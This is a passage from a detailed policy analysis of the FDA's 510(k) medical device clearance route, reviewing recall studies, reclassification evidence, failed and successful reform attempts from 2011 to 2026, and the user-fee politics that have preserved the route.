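The absolute risk is still low. If an ordinary cleared device has a 0.9% chance of a Class I recall within nine years, as Dubin and colleagues estimated, a device with 6.4 times that risk has a chance of just under 6%. Most devices with a recalled predicate would never have a serious recall, but a reviewer would have good reason to look at them more closely.

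It is harder to say why the risk is higher. Some kinds of product are more prone to serious recalls. A new ventilator will normally cite an older ventilator, so both may be recalled even if FDA compares them perfectly. Matching can remove this effect only if the comparison devices are similar enough in type and use. The same company may also have made both products in the same badly run factory. The explanation most damaging to 510(k) is that the new device copied a fault from the old one and FDA counted the similarity in the new device's favor. All three probably happen, and the 6.4 figure doesn't separate them.

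Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used a larger sample and a broader definition of recall. They examined 35,176 devices that FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, and 4,007 of them (11.4%) had a Class I or II recall by the end of 2020. They estimated how many percentage points each feature of a filing added to the chance of a recall.

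Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a recall risk 9.3 percentage points higher (confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). That is a large increase, but only 0.8% of the devices, or about 280, had such predicates. Barring these predicates may be sensible, but even if their recalls explained the whole difference, it would have prevented only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls.

The number of predicates mattered less for any one device. A filing with one standard deviation more predicates than average had a recall risk 1.25 percentage points higher. Maisel had seen a similar pattern and warned against overinterpreting it. Filings with many predicates often cover many products, as with diagnostic tests, so there are more products that could fail.

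The risk of recall was 0.78 points lower when the newest predicate was one standard deviation older, which is the opposite of what critics of old predicates would expect. Perhaps an older predicate is safer to build on because its faults have had time to emerge. Or companies may cite very recent predicates mainly in fields where products change quickly and recalls are already more common.

One member of the team, Karaca-Mandic, said that 510(k) "energizes innovation and competition" but that more guidance could make patients safer, according to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023). The team did not see its findings as a reason to abolish the route.

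### Predicting recalls with an algorithm

If a filing's contents help predict recalls, FDA might use them to decide which devices need the most attention. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024) tested this idea on nearly 32,000 devices that FDA cleared from 2008 to 2020. *Management Science* published the paper in August 2026.

The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 70% of the devices and tested it on the rest. The model estimates the chance of a recall from facts in the filing, such as the medical specialty, the company's country, and the age and recall history of the predicates. In pairs of one device that was later recalled and one that was not, it rated the recalled device as riskier about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

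The researchers then designed a rule with two cutoffs. FDA would clear devices with a predicted risk below 6.0% and reject those above 17.7%, with only a brief human check in either case. Its reviewers would examine the devices in between as they do now. In the test group, the rule cleared about 28% of devices, rejected 12% and left 60% to the reviewers. These shares are the basis for the paper's estimate that FDA's workload would fall by 40.5%.

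The rule would have stopped 325 of the roughly 990 devices that were later recalled, or 32.9%. It would also have rejected about 830 devices that had no recalls, so about 72% of its rejections would have been mistakes. Part of the gain comes from letting fewer devices through, so the recall rate among those still on the market would have fallen by less, about 24%, from 10.3% to about 7.9%.

Zhalechian and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they assume that FDA reviewers would decide the middle group exactly as before, even with more time and a risk score to help them. The estimate may be too optimistic in other ways. The researchers divided the devices at random rather than by date, so they trained the model partly on devices newer than some of those they tested it on. Rejected companies would also have strong reason to contest a statistical prediction, and handling their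 challenges would use up some of the time saved.

The model predicts whether a device will be recalled, not whether it is dangerous. One of its strongest predictors is that the company is American. The researchers suspect that this reflects more frequent inspections and American liability law, not just worse products. FDA could hardly reject a device because its maker is American. It could more easily adopt the paper's milder suggestion and use the score to choose which filings need closer review.

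The paper also estimates savings of $1.7 billion a year, about 1.1% of American spending on devices. The estimate values recalled units at what Medicare allows for similar products. The true saving could be larger, because the estimate leaves out the cost of injuries. It could also be smaller, because the estimate leaves out the cost to companies whose devices FDA would wrongly reject, and because some recalls require only a correction, not a replacement.

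The researchers measured how often a device's predicates came from a different specialty or product category, and neither measure was among the 15 best predictors of a recall. This doesn't settle whether predicate drift makes recalls more likely, because the categories are too broad. A metal-on-metal hip with a larger ball, for example, would fall in the same specialty and product category as its predicate.

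### Testing, access and new products

Zhalechian and colleagues argue that wrongly rejecting a device does patients little harm because the predicate, or something like it, is probably still on sale. This is reasonable for a single copy of an existing device but less convincing for a policy that rejects one filing in eight, because companies may respond by developing fewer products. Stricter review also costs money before any rejection. A survey of 204 mostly young companies, cited in Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), found an average FDA-related cost of $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a PMA device.

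Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied what patients gain and lose from more testing. They compared the American and European markets from 2004 to 2013 for coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open. Stents are Class III devices that need PMA in the United States, so the study concerns the value of trials for high-risk products, not 510(k). Regulators in both markets required evidence of safety, but only FDA also required evidence of effectiveness.

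On average, European doctors could choose among 39 stents and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But researchers had published a trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval. The average trial had 280 patients for the Europe-only stents and 1,313 for the FDA-approved ones.

To see whether the extra trials were useful, Grennan and Town tracked how often European hospitals used each stent. Use of stents that were also in American trials became steadier and increased as results came in. Use of the other stents showed neither pattern, even though doctors were implanting them all the time. Grennan and Town concluded that doctors learned from the trials and hardly at all from ordinary use.

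They then estimated how much testing would give the greatest total benefit, weighing better information against the losses from delay. The best trial length was at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, which was statistically indistinguishable from American policy. Europe could have increased total benefit by 3% to 7% by requiring more testing.

This weakens the argument that years of use can stand in for evidence about a predicate. Nobody was systematically linking stents to patients' outcomes, so doctors learned little from using them. The result may not apply to simpler devices, whose faults are easier to see, but it probably applies to many implants. Grennan and Town also found that if monitoring after sale could be as informative as a trial, at no extra cost, the total benefit would rise by 15% to 18%, which is an upper limit because good monitoring costs money.

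In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device through approval waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. Stern estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market. The device's technical novelty explained little of the difference. These were PMA devices, but De Novo classification also puts the first company at a disadvantage.

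### Moving from approval to clearance

The most direct evidence on the effects of the two routes comes from device types that FDA moved from one to the other. Rogers studied 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, which let companies use 510(k) instead of PMA. He compared them with similar types that FDA did not move, types for related conditions, and types that FDA moved only later. Before the moves, the groups had followed similar trends.

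Afterward, patent filings and new device submissions rose by 140% to more than 300%, depending on the comparison group. Other inventors cited the new patents two to three times as often, so companies were not just filing more trivial ones. The number of companies entering the field for the first time rose by 600%, though from only one every ten years per device type. Serious adverse event reports rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

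Rogers also looked at device types that FDA moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. Patenting rose by 62%, although this was not statistically significant under his preferred comparison. The price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%, and serious adverse events declined. He attributes the decline in adverse events to companies losing a legal defense. While their products were in Class II, they could often answer an injury lawsuit by pointing to their compliance with FDA's rules. Without that defense, they had more reason to make the products safe. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, which have more to lose in court, and it did not appear after a later round of moves, when the defense was already gone.

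Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, questioned the safety results in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which responded to an earlier version of the paper. FDA's database of adverse events grew greatly during the 1990s, as hospitals, distributors and manufacturers began reporting to it at different times. Many of the moves to Class I happened in the same period. If the new reporting rules affected some device types more than others, they could account for part of the apparent improvement in safety.

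The 2025 version includes checks that reduce this concern. Rogers measured serious events as a share of all reports, which should cancel out general changes in reporting, and as a rate per medical procedure where he had the data. His conclusions held, but he could link procedures to only 3 of the 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II. With so few types, a real increase in harm could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

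Fiedler also doubted that the results would apply to other Class III devices, because FDA chose to move types it considered less risky. Rogers accepts that his estimates apply to lower-risk types within each class. His work is good evidence that PMA had been holding back products such as contact lenses, but no evidence that FDA could safely have cleared metal-on-metal hips.

### No finding of safety and no crisis

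In 2011, the Institute of Medicine committee concluded that clearance is not a finding of safety and that there was no public health crisis. These conclusions are compatible, because a device can be safe even if FDA never checked. But the second is only limited reassurance, because the committee also found that the information collected after sale was too poor to be a useful guide to how safe and effective devices were. A serious problem with one type of implant could go unnoticed in such data for years.

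The committee thought it impossible to tell from existing data whether 510(k) had helped or hindered innovation. Rogers has since partly answered that question, at least for device types near the boundary between classes. For those device types, replacing approval with clearance led to many more products, with no clear loss of safety.

This evidence does not show whether comparison lets through worse or better devices on average than approval would, because no one has sent similar devices through both routes and followed the patients. Recalled predicates are a useful warning, and FDA can act on it without abandoning comparison. But researchers cannot tell from recall studies how many injuries a stricter review would have prevented, because a table of recalls counts the ASR XL the same as any other device with a Class II recall. They need records that link individual devices to what happened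 to patients, as the Australian hip registry does.

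## Attempts to replace or update the route, 2011 to 2026

The Institute of Medicine committee wanted records of that kind in 2011 to help design a replacement for the 510(k) route. Congress has kept the route. FDA has since tried several times to tighten it through guidance, with little success, and both Congress and FDA have loosened it in places.

| Attempt | Kind | Power it needed | Result by late 2026 |
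|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine report, 2011 | Replacement | New law | Congress has not acted on it |
| Draft guidance on device changes, 2011 | Tightening | FDA guidance | Congress made FDA withdraw it |
| Limit on data requests, 2012 | Loosening | New law | In force |
| Plan to discourage predicates over ten years old, 2018 | Tightening | None to discourage them, a new law to forbid them | FDA set no age limit |
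| Safety and Performance Based Pathway, 2019 | Optional substitute for direct comparison | FDA guidance | Open to a few types of device |
| Drafts on predicates, clinical data and implants, 2023 | Tightening | FDA guidance | Apparently still drafts |
| Exemption of 13 product codes, 2026 | Loosening | FDA's existing power to exempt | In effect while FDA writes the formal rule |

### The proposal to start again

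By 2009 journalists and consumer groups were reporting on harmful devices, while companies were complaining to FDA that reviews had become so burdensome that useful products were reaching patients late. That September FDA's device center set up a working group on the 510(k) process. It also commissioned a study from the Institute of Medicine, which it asked whether the process protected patients optimally and promoted innovation in support of public health and, if not, what changes to the law, the regulations or FDA's administration would achieve those goals.

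The committee published its answer on 29 July 2011. It recommended no specific changes to the 510(k) process because it thought further investment in it would waste FDA's scarce resources. It recommended instead that FDA collect the information needed to design a new framework for Class II devices, and that Congress write the framework into law once that information was adequate.

The committee's case against repairing the route rested on the legal standard. FDA has to clear a device that is equivalent to any device already in Class II, even though it had never independently assessed the safety of most of those devices. More data in each filing would make the comparison more accurate, but an accurate comparison with an unassessed device doesn't establish that either one is safe. The committee therefore concluded that 510(k) "cannot be transformed into a premarket evaluation of safety and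 effectiveness" as long as equivalence to any cleared device is enough.

The argument depends on the word "any." It would not apply to a rule that allowed comparison only with devices already shown to be safe and effective. The committee seems to have recognized this, since it suggested that the performance of comparable devices might be part of the evidence under a new framework. Its chair, David Challoner, made a similar point in Cardiovascular Business' *IOM chair discusses 510(k) report*, saying that if FDA had a good system for monitoring devices after sale, data on the predicate should be part of the case for a new device. So the committee's objection was to comparison with products about which too little was known.

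It listed qualities that the new framework should have, such as being risk-based, predictable and grounded in sound science. It also suggested one candidate, a modified form of De Novo classification, and advised FDA to run a pilot. Under that process, FDA would assess the risks and benefits of each Class II device directly. If little was known about a device before sale, FDA might clear it on condition that the company followed patients through a registry. Challoner thought that stronger monitoring could allow companies to gather less data before sale.

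### How FDA, industry and Shapiro replied

FDA rejected the main recommendation the same day. Jeffrey Shuren, the head of its device center, said that the 510(k) process "should not be eliminated" but the agency was open to other improvements, according to the National Law Review (2011). FDA arranged a public meeting for September and invited comments. The National Law Review described the report's reception as largely critical and its central proposal as unlikely to be adopted.

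Many manufacturers preferred the reforms that FDA was already planning. Challoner complained that the industry would call any change a threat to innovation before hearing what the change was, and he called that claim "just nonsense." His committee had found only opinions on whether 510(k) helped or hindered innovation. This weakened the industry's warning, but it also meant the committee could not promise that a replacement would do better.

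Shapiro wrote the fullest defense of the existing route three years later. He disputed the committee's reading of the law and called its concern theoretical, because the committee had not identified a single cleared device as unsafe and the device types of 1976 had by then been in clinical use for at least 38 years. If unsafe Class II devices were causing a crisis, he argued, FDA and doctors would know about it. The history of vaginal mesh, a Class II device at the time, counts against this argument. Surgeons had been using mesh made for prolapse for about ten years before FDA recognized how common its serious complications were.

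Shapiro is more persuasive about what FDA would lose if it stopped comparing new devices with predicates. In a PMA review, FDA generally may not use what it learned from a competitor's application unless the competitor agrees. The agency and the company can also spend much of the review deciding what test results would count as success. In a 510(k) review, the predicate supplies a benchmark, and reviewers can concentrate on what is new.

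He compares the system to the common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions and old precedents gradually fall out of use. But a high court can overrule a bad precedent, and FDA's power to undo a clearance is much less certain. In 2001 the agency proposed a rule setting out when it could do so, but never finalized the rule.

Shapiro proposed a much smaller change than the committee did. FDA's reviewers write a memorandum explaining each clearance, and the office that handles diagnostic tests had been publishing its memoranda since 2004. Shapiro wanted the larger office that reviews most other devices to publish its memoranda too, mainly so that companies could predict what FDA would ask of them. This would also have made it easier for researchers to trace predicate chains.

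### Whether the missing design mattered

The committee did not draw up a replacement because it thought the available data were inadequate. That was a good reason, since a design based on those data might have been as unworkable as the performance standards of 1976.

Even so, the report was easy to set aside because it did not include a design for a replacement. Shuren could reject replacement without saying what was wrong with a specific alternative, and a sympathetic member of Congress had no proposal to turn into a bill. The committee had also made replacement depend on information that would have to be collected by FDA, which did not want to replace the route.

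Without a design for the replacement, nobody could estimate its cost either. If every device that FDA cleared in 2025 had needed a De Novo review, FDA would have had about 120 times as many of those reviews to complete. At the current standard fees, companies would have paid about $526 million more, before small-business discounts. The committee presumably had something cheaper in mind, since it wanted FDA to speed up the process.

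The committee may have done more damage by not addressing smaller reforms. In January 2011 FDA had published a plan with 25 proposals. It intended to carry out 18 and referred the seven most contentious to the committee. One of the seven was to seek power to make studies after sale a condition of clearance. Others would have clarified when FDA could rescind a clearance and when a device should stop serving as a predicate. FDA was also considering a new "Class IIb" of devices that would typically need clinical data, and a change in the law to let it consider likely uses that a company had left off the label.

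These proposals addressed problems that the hip and mesh cases had exposed. But they reached the committee too late in its work for it to study them fully. FDA received unwanted advice to replace the route and no endorsement of the stricter rules it was considering.

A finished design would probably not have persuaded Congress either. The House bill of 1988 contained a simple and specific standard, but the Senate did not pass it. Some of the committee's narrower advice was more successful. The committee urged FDA to finish dealing with the old Class III device types, which FDA did in 2019.

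### The guidance that Congress withdrew

FDA had already issued one of its own reforms in draft when the committee published. After FDA clears a device, the company must file a new 510(k) before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device." The company decides whether a change is that significant. If it thinks not, it records its reasons in its own files and goes ahead. In July 2011, FDA issued draft guidance on these decisions to replace its 1997 guidance.

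In the notice announcing the draft, *Draft Guidance for Industry and Food and Drug Administration Staff* (2011), FDA said that it was following its longstanding policy. It wanted to cover software and other fast-changing technology, and to clarify which changes did not need a filing. Jennifer Newberger, a lawyer writing for the FDA Law Blog, read the draft differently. In *FDA Issues Draft Guidance, "510(k) Device Modifications"* (2011), she wrote that it looked much like the 1997 guidance at first glance. But she found that many changes companies had previously just documented would now need a 510(k), and found none that had needed a 510(k) and would now only need documenting, according to Gaffney (2014), in *In Major Victory for Industry, FDA says Existing 510(k) Guidance to Remain*.

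The law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) reported that the trade association AdvaMed had surveyed the industry and predicted that the draft would increase the number of 510(k)s by 300% to 500%. An increase of that size from the 2,895 clearances of fiscal 2013 would mean about 11,600 to 17,400 a year. Companies had an incentive to estimate high because they were trying to stop the draft. But even a doubling would have strained the agency, which was already struggling with delays.

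Shuren said that FDA had not meant to force more filings and planned to issue a revised draft, according to Citeline's *CDRH Plans To Redraft Maligned 510(k) Modifications Proposal*. In 2012, while the House and Senate were reconciling their bills, he told a meeting of device manufacturers that FDA still planned to issue the guidance, BioWorld reported.

That July Congress ordered FDA to withdraw the draft, in section 604 of the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act. FDA could not use the draft in any review or enforcement decision. It had 18 months to report to Congress on how it interpreted the main terms, such as "could significantly affect." It could not issue another draft until it had delivered that report, and it had to wait a further year before issuing a final guidance. If FDA took the full 18 months, it could not finalize anything before early 2015. Until then the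 1997 guidance stayed in effect, and FDA had to keep interpreting it as it always had.

In section 604, Congress was stopping FDA from tightening the existing route, not answering the Institute of Medicine committee's proposal to replace it. O'Reilly connects the withdrawn draft with the Institute's report, but section 604 does not mention the Institute. Congress identified the draft by its title and its date, 27 July 2011, two days before the committee published. In its notice, which an official had signed on 21 July, FDA traced the draft to its own working group and its January plan. These dates also fit the committee's statement that FDA issued the draft after the committee had finished its work. O'Reilly's link is understandable, since both documents came out of the review that FDA began in 2009 and appeared in the same week.

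FDA backed down in its report to Congress in early 2014. It acknowledged that patient and consumer groups generally favored a stricter system, but it called the 1997 guidance "a solid foundation" that should stay mostly unchanged. It promised clearer definitions, more examples and separate guidance on software. The software guidance would address a reasonable complaint from the industry, which had feared that every app update would need a new filing. FDA issued its next draft five years after the first, on 8 August 2016, according to the lawyers Bruyere and Hall (2016).

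The dispute mattered for predicate drift. If a company makes six small changes to a device without submitting any of them for review, the device that patients receive may differ a good deal from the one FDA cleared. The 2011 draft would have brought more of these changes before a reviewer. It would also have used reviewers' time on many harmless changes, and neither FDA nor the industry had good figures on how many would be harmless.

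In the same law, Congress also made the route less demanding. The "least burdensome" rule of 1997 had limited FDA to requesting "necessary" information, and Congress now defined "necessary" as the minimum required. It also stated that the standard for equivalence had not changed, so in practice the definition gave companies a stronger position when they disputed requests for data.

In another provision, Congress took a small step toward the committee's thinking by making its favored route, De Novo classification, easier to use for devices that were new in kind. Companies with no predicate could apply directly, without first having a 510(k) rejected, and FDA had 120 days to decide instead of 60. A device with a suitable predicate still went through 510(k), and FDA could decline a De Novo request if it found one.

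### A limit on the age of predicates

In 2018 FDA announced a plan to discourage companies from using predicates more than ten years old, so that they would compare their products with more modern ones. FDA could encourage this, but under the 1990 Act it could not require it.

Citeline's *An FDA Age-Based Predicate Policy Would Be Arbitrary, Reg Experts Complain* reported that regulatory experts called a cutoff based on a predicate's age arbitrary, and that some argued Congress should have to approve any such policy. The critics had a good case that the cutoff was arbitrary, because some devices, such as condoms, change so little that an old predicate can be as useful as a new one. Everhart and colleagues later found that devices whose newest predicate was older had a slightly lower risk of recall.

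The plan would also have missed the best-known failure, the ASR XL hip, because DePuy could have relied on its own recent ASR cups as predicates. A company can build a long chain of recent predicates, and each will pass an age test no matter how much the newest device differs from the first.

FDA did not set an age limit for predicates. A limit would have required few companies to change much, since the median predicate in Shapiro's sample was less than five years old, though the oldest was 29. In 2023, FDA recommended judging predicates by their safety record and by how companies had tested them.

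### Fixed criteria instead of a predicate

The Safety and Performance Based Pathway, which FDA launched in September 2019, came closer to dealing with drift. FDA publishes performance criteria for a few well-understood types of device. A company that wants to sell a Foley catheter, a tube that drains the bladder, can show that its catheter meets the criteria instead of testing it directly against an older catheter. The legal standard is still substantial equivalence, so FDA needed no new law.

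If every new catheter has to meet the same published figures, small losses cannot accumulate from one product to the next. Five years earlier, Shapiro had objected that experts who must agree on such standards tend to settle on the least demanding version, and that technology begins to outgrow a standard as soon as they adopt it. By contrast, every clearance updates the available predicates. His objection is weaker for the simple products that FDA chose than for fast-changing ones.

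*FDA details proposed 510(k) modernization with trio of draft guidances* (Craven, 2023) reports that FDA had issued ten guidances with criteria by September 2023. They covered products such as surgical sutures, bone screws, plates for broken bones and soft daily-wear contact lenses, and FDA promised more. FDA never planned to cover all 1,100 types of device it had put in Class II by 1987, but at two and a half guidances a year, doing so would take 440 years. This pace is similar to FDA's earlier trouble with performance standards.

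Craven's account of FDA's progress gives the number of guidances but not the number of devices that companies have brought to market through the 2019 pathway. Use of an older option, the "abbreviated 510(k)," gives a rough idea of how popular the pathway might be. Under that option, a company can declare that its device conforms to a recognized standard. Shapiro found that only 14 of 471 clearances in the first two months of 2013, or 3%, had used it. The 2019 pathway is open to far fewer types of device, so its share is probably smaller. The pathway is also optional, and a company whose device would not meet the criteria can still look for a predicate that the device matches.

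### Three drafts in September 2023

FDA tried again in September 2023 with three draft guidances on the evidence in ordinary 510(k) filings. In them it returned to several ideas it had sent to the Institute of Medicine in 2011.

In the first draft, on choosing predicates, FDA recommended a device that its maker had tested by well-established methods and that had met or exceeded expectations for safety and performance. The predicate should also have no unresolved safety problems related to its use or design, and no design-related recalls. The study by Kadakia and colleagues provided some evidence for the advice on recalls.

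This advice covers only the device that a company cites as its predicate, not the earlier devices on which that predicate's own clearance relied. A company copying Ethicon's TVT sling could have followed the advice on recalls even though TVT's own predicate, ProteGen, had been recalled. FDA would therefore stop some faults from passing directly from one product to the next, but would not necessarily catch faults already carried over from earlier devices.

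In the second draft, FDA listed four situations in which a company should provide clinical data: the new device has different indications for use from the predicate, its technology differs, laboratory and animal tests cannot settle whether it is equivalent, or it carries a new or greater risk. Vaginal mesh fitted the first and arguably the last, so if reviewers in the early 2000s had followed this draft, they would have had good reason to ask for a trial.

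The third draft set out what FDA expected for implants in laboratory testing, clinical testing, labeling and evidence of patients' experience. At the same time, FDA asked the makers of preamendments devices to compare the versions they were selling with those from before May 1976, 47 years earlier, because a significant change would mean the current version needed a 510(k).

FDA could issue the drafts without a new law, but guidance does not bind companies, even in final form. FDA stated in the predicate draft that companies could use another approach if it satisfied the statute. BioWorld nevertheless thought the industry might see the draft as little more than an attempt to limit which devices companies could cite. A recommendation can influence companies in practice, because a company that ignores it may expect harder questions from the reviewer.

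In its user-fee agreement with the industry, FDA had also committed to cutting the average total time for a 510(k) decision from 128 days in 2023 to 112 in 2027, according to MedTech Dive. More clinical data would help reviewers judge a device, but reading the data would take time, and gathering them could delay the filing by much longer.

Shuren said in 2023 that FDA intended to finalize all three draft guidances. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes them only on its "Under Construction" list, for documents that FDA means to develop as resources permit, and not on either list of guidances that the agency planned to publish that year. In March 2026, one of the three, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), still carried the label "Not for implementation."

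*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA's top priorities for the year that began in October 2026 include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots. All three drafts therefore appear to be unfinished more than three years after FDA issued them. FDA has not necessarily abandoned them. It was also working on the surgical robot guidance in fiscal 2026, and published a draft in September 2026.

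### The exemptions of June 2026

FDA moved more quickly when it wanted to remove a requirement. On 5 June 2026 it announced that it intended to exempt devices in 13 product codes, its narrow device categories, from 510(k). The devices had never been assigned to a class. The law firm Knobbe Martens (2026) described them as generally simple, low-risk products used in fields such as ear, nose and throat care, plastic surgery and physical medicine.

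A formal exemption requires rulemaking, which was still under way. In the meantime, FDA used its enforcement discretion, choosing not to enforce the filing requirement. Companies must still register, list their products, label them properly and follow FDA's rules on manufacturing quality. Products that contain an antimicrobial agent still need a 510(k).

Most companies had little reason to object, though those already selling such products may face more competitors. Knobbe Martens points out that when companies file fewer 510(k)s, they disclose less about their products to the public. For simple devices, this is probably a small loss compared with the benefit of freeing reviewers to work on riskier ones, which both the Institute of Medicine and FDA's defenders wanted.

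The exemptions took effect immediately, while the 2023 drafts were by then almost three years old and still not in effect. Part of the reason is that FDA needs less evidence to drop the review of a simple product than to ask for more data on an implant. The law also makes it easier for FDA to loosen requirements than to tighten them. FDA can stop enforcing a filing requirement on its own authority, but even a final guidance would not let it refuse a lawful predicate just because a better one was available.

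## Why FDA, companies and Congress kept the route

FDA can loosen the 510(k) route more easily than it can tighten it. Congress could change that, but it has left its 1990 definition of substantial equivalence essentially unchanged for 36 years. Companies had a lot to lose from a move to premarket approval (PMA), and FDA lacked the staff to carry it out. Congress could have paid for the staff, but it had little to gain politically from doing so.

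### What companies would lose

In the survey of companies that Rogers cites, FDA-related costs averaged $51 million more for a PMA device than for a 510(k) device. Approval also takes many months longer than clearance. If FDA required approval instead, companies would lose the value of the clearances they already hold. Suppose a company sells a cleared infusion pump and brings out a new version every two years. Each version can cite the one before, so every clearance makes the next one cheaper. If FDA moved infusion pumps to Class III, the company would have to seek approval for the pumps it already sells and could no longer use its old clearances as predicates.

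A large company with a successful device might welcome stricter review because it could keep rivals out. Competitors can cite a company's cleared device as a predicate, but FDA generally cannot use the data in one company's PMA to approve another's product. Rogers found that many more companies entered a field after FDA moved its devices from approval to clearance, so requiring approval seems to limit competition.

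When FDA considered moving prolapse mesh to Class III, four manufacturers and the trade association AdvaMed opposed it. Large companies sell many types of device and revise them often, so they would have to pay for approval repeatedly. Small companies would find the money hardest to raise, and about 51% of the companies that filed 510(k)s in fiscal 2025 qualified as small businesses, according to the FDA fact sheet *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

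### How much work approval would be

FDA received 4,151 510(k)s that year. In 2005 it spent an average of $18,200 to review a 510(k) and $870,000 to review a PMA, according to a study described by the trade publication DOTmed. The table shows what the 2025 filings would cost to review at those averages, compared with the device program's 2024 budget of $791 million.

| Share of 510(k)s moved to PMA | Filings a year | Extra review cost | Compared with the 2024 budget |
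|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | $35 million | 4% |
| 5% | 208 | $177 million | 22% |
| 10% | 415 | $354 million | 45% |
| All | 4,151 | $3.5 billion | 4.5 times |

Inflation since 2005 makes these figures too low. But many 510(k)s are for changes to existing devices, and FDA would review some of those changes as PMA supplements, which take less work than full PMAs. Companies would also file less often if each filing cost more.

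At the 1,200 hours per PMA that FDA reported in 1987, 4,151 reviews would occupy about 2,400 people full time. That is more than the entire device center employed in 2024 (2,260, according to MedTech Dive).

Moving every filing to approval was therefore never realistic, but hardly anyone proposed it. The Institute of Medicine had in mind something closer to De Novo classification. Moving one filing in twenty to approval would be more feasible. The extra cost of $177 million would strain FDA, but it is only about 0.1% of what Americans spend on devices.

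The companies' own costs would be much larger. If each of those 208 devices cost an extra $51 million to bring to market, as the survey suggests, the total would exceed $10 billion a year. The real figure would be lower because companies would abandon some of the products, but patients would then lose any benefit from those products. A selective move would be worth this much only for devices that can do serious and lasting harm.

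According to the study that DOTmed describes, the cost gap "creates an incentive" for FDA to rely on 510(k), because Congress has not provided enough money for anything else. This fits FDA's behavior in the 1980s, but it doesn't explain why FDA took until 2016 to call for applications for metal-on-metal hips, even though it expected only seven.

### Congress and the patients

A member of Congress who votes for stricter review imposes costs on particular companies, perhaps in the member's own district. The Congressional Research Service (2009) told Congress that the goals of device availability and safety may conflict, and that new requirements can raise development costs. It also reported that the products of venture-backed biotechnology and device companies supported nearly 494,000 jobs in 2006.

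The people who would benefit are harder to find because they are future patients who do not know that they would otherwise receive a bad implant. Patients and doctors seldom know which route a device took. FDA forbids companies to present a clearance as an official approval, but surgeons do not have to explain the difference to patients.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that laws with concentrated costs and scattered benefits usually pass only with the help of a scandal, or of a skilled advocate who can use one. The device laws of 1976 and 1990 fit this pattern well. Congress passed the first after failures of the Dalkon Shield and the second after failures of the Björk-Shiley heart valve, both of which House subcommittees had publicized.

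The 2012 law does not fit this pattern. Congress passed it within two years of the ASR XL recall and a year after FDA's stronger warning about vaginal mesh. The law made it easier for FDA to require approval of the old Class III types, but it also blocked FDA's draft guidance on device changes and left the clearance standard unchanged. Unlike in 1990, Congress was also renewing FDA's user fees, on terms that FDA had negotiated with the industry.

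### User fees and the 2026 agreement

Device companies have paid FDA to review their products since 2002. Congress authorizes these fees by law for five years at a time. Before each renewal, FDA and the industry's trade groups negotiate how much companies will pay and how fast FDA will work. FDA consults patient and consumer groups in separate meetings, recorded in minutes such as FDA's *Stakeholder Consultation Meetings on MDUFA VI Reauthorization* (2026).

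Fees supplied more than half of the device program's budget in 2024. FDA's authority to collect them expires on 30 September 2027, according to a notice in the Federal Register, and Congress can hardly let it lapse. Renewal bills are therefore a good place to put other provisions on devices. The 2012 renewal bill included the order to withdraw the draft guidance.

Fees cannot explain why the route survived its first 26 years, but they do give companies a regular say in what FDA spends money on, which companies used in 2022. FDA wanted to build a system to actively look for problems with devices already on sale, at an estimated cost of $8 million a year. It proposed using fees to pay for part of its monitoring, but "industry did not agree to this change," according to a GAO report quoted by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. FDA also asked Congress for an extra $3 million for fiscal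 2024 and did not get it.

The industry had a legal argument for this refusal, since the fees are for work done before a device goes on sale. But the refusal is more revealing than the industry's opposition to clinical trials, because monitoring doesn't delay any product and $8 million is about 1% of the program's budget. Companies that defend light review before sale should want good monitoring afterward.

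FDA and the industry reached their next agreement in principle by April 2026, in what RAPS called a "record timeline." The draft, FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, appeared in July and mostly changes how FDA and companies communicate. A company with a narrow follow-up question before filing would get a written answer within 45 days. A De Novo applicant would get a meeting in the first 30 days of review. FDA would also try reviewing a device at the same time as at least two foreign regulators. Filing fees would fall in fiscal 2028, and foreign companies would pay a larger share of the total.

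The draft sets no faster review goals than the last agreement did. The goal for the average total time of a 510(k) starts at 128 days in fiscal 2028 and falls to 112 in 2032, a level the previous agreement's goal had already reached. The goal for a PMA stays at 285 days. Actual averages in the first half of 2026 were much longer, at about 156 days for a 510(k) and 599 days for a PMA.

Those averages resemble much older ones. GAO found that a 510(k) filed in fiscal 2010 took 161 days on average, and that an original PMA filed in fiscal 2008 took 627. Fees do not seem to have made reviews much faster overall, though the methods of counting may differ and 510(k) filings have since become much longer.

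The draft fee agreement does not change the equivalence test, a company's freedom to choose its predicate, or the evidence the company must supply. According to FDA's fact sheet, there are "no new major initiatives." A fee agreement could not change the legal standard anyway. The draft also states that nothing in it prevents FDA from protecting public health.

It does influence what FDA's staff work on. FDA promises to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 days, counting only its own review time, but the draft sets no comparable goal for finding faulty devices after they are cleared. Fee money for "real-world evidence" (data from ordinary medical care) must go "solely" to uses before sale. If any of it goes to NEST, the national system for collecting such data, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association will appoint at least four members of NEST's governing board and hold at least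 a quarter of the seats.

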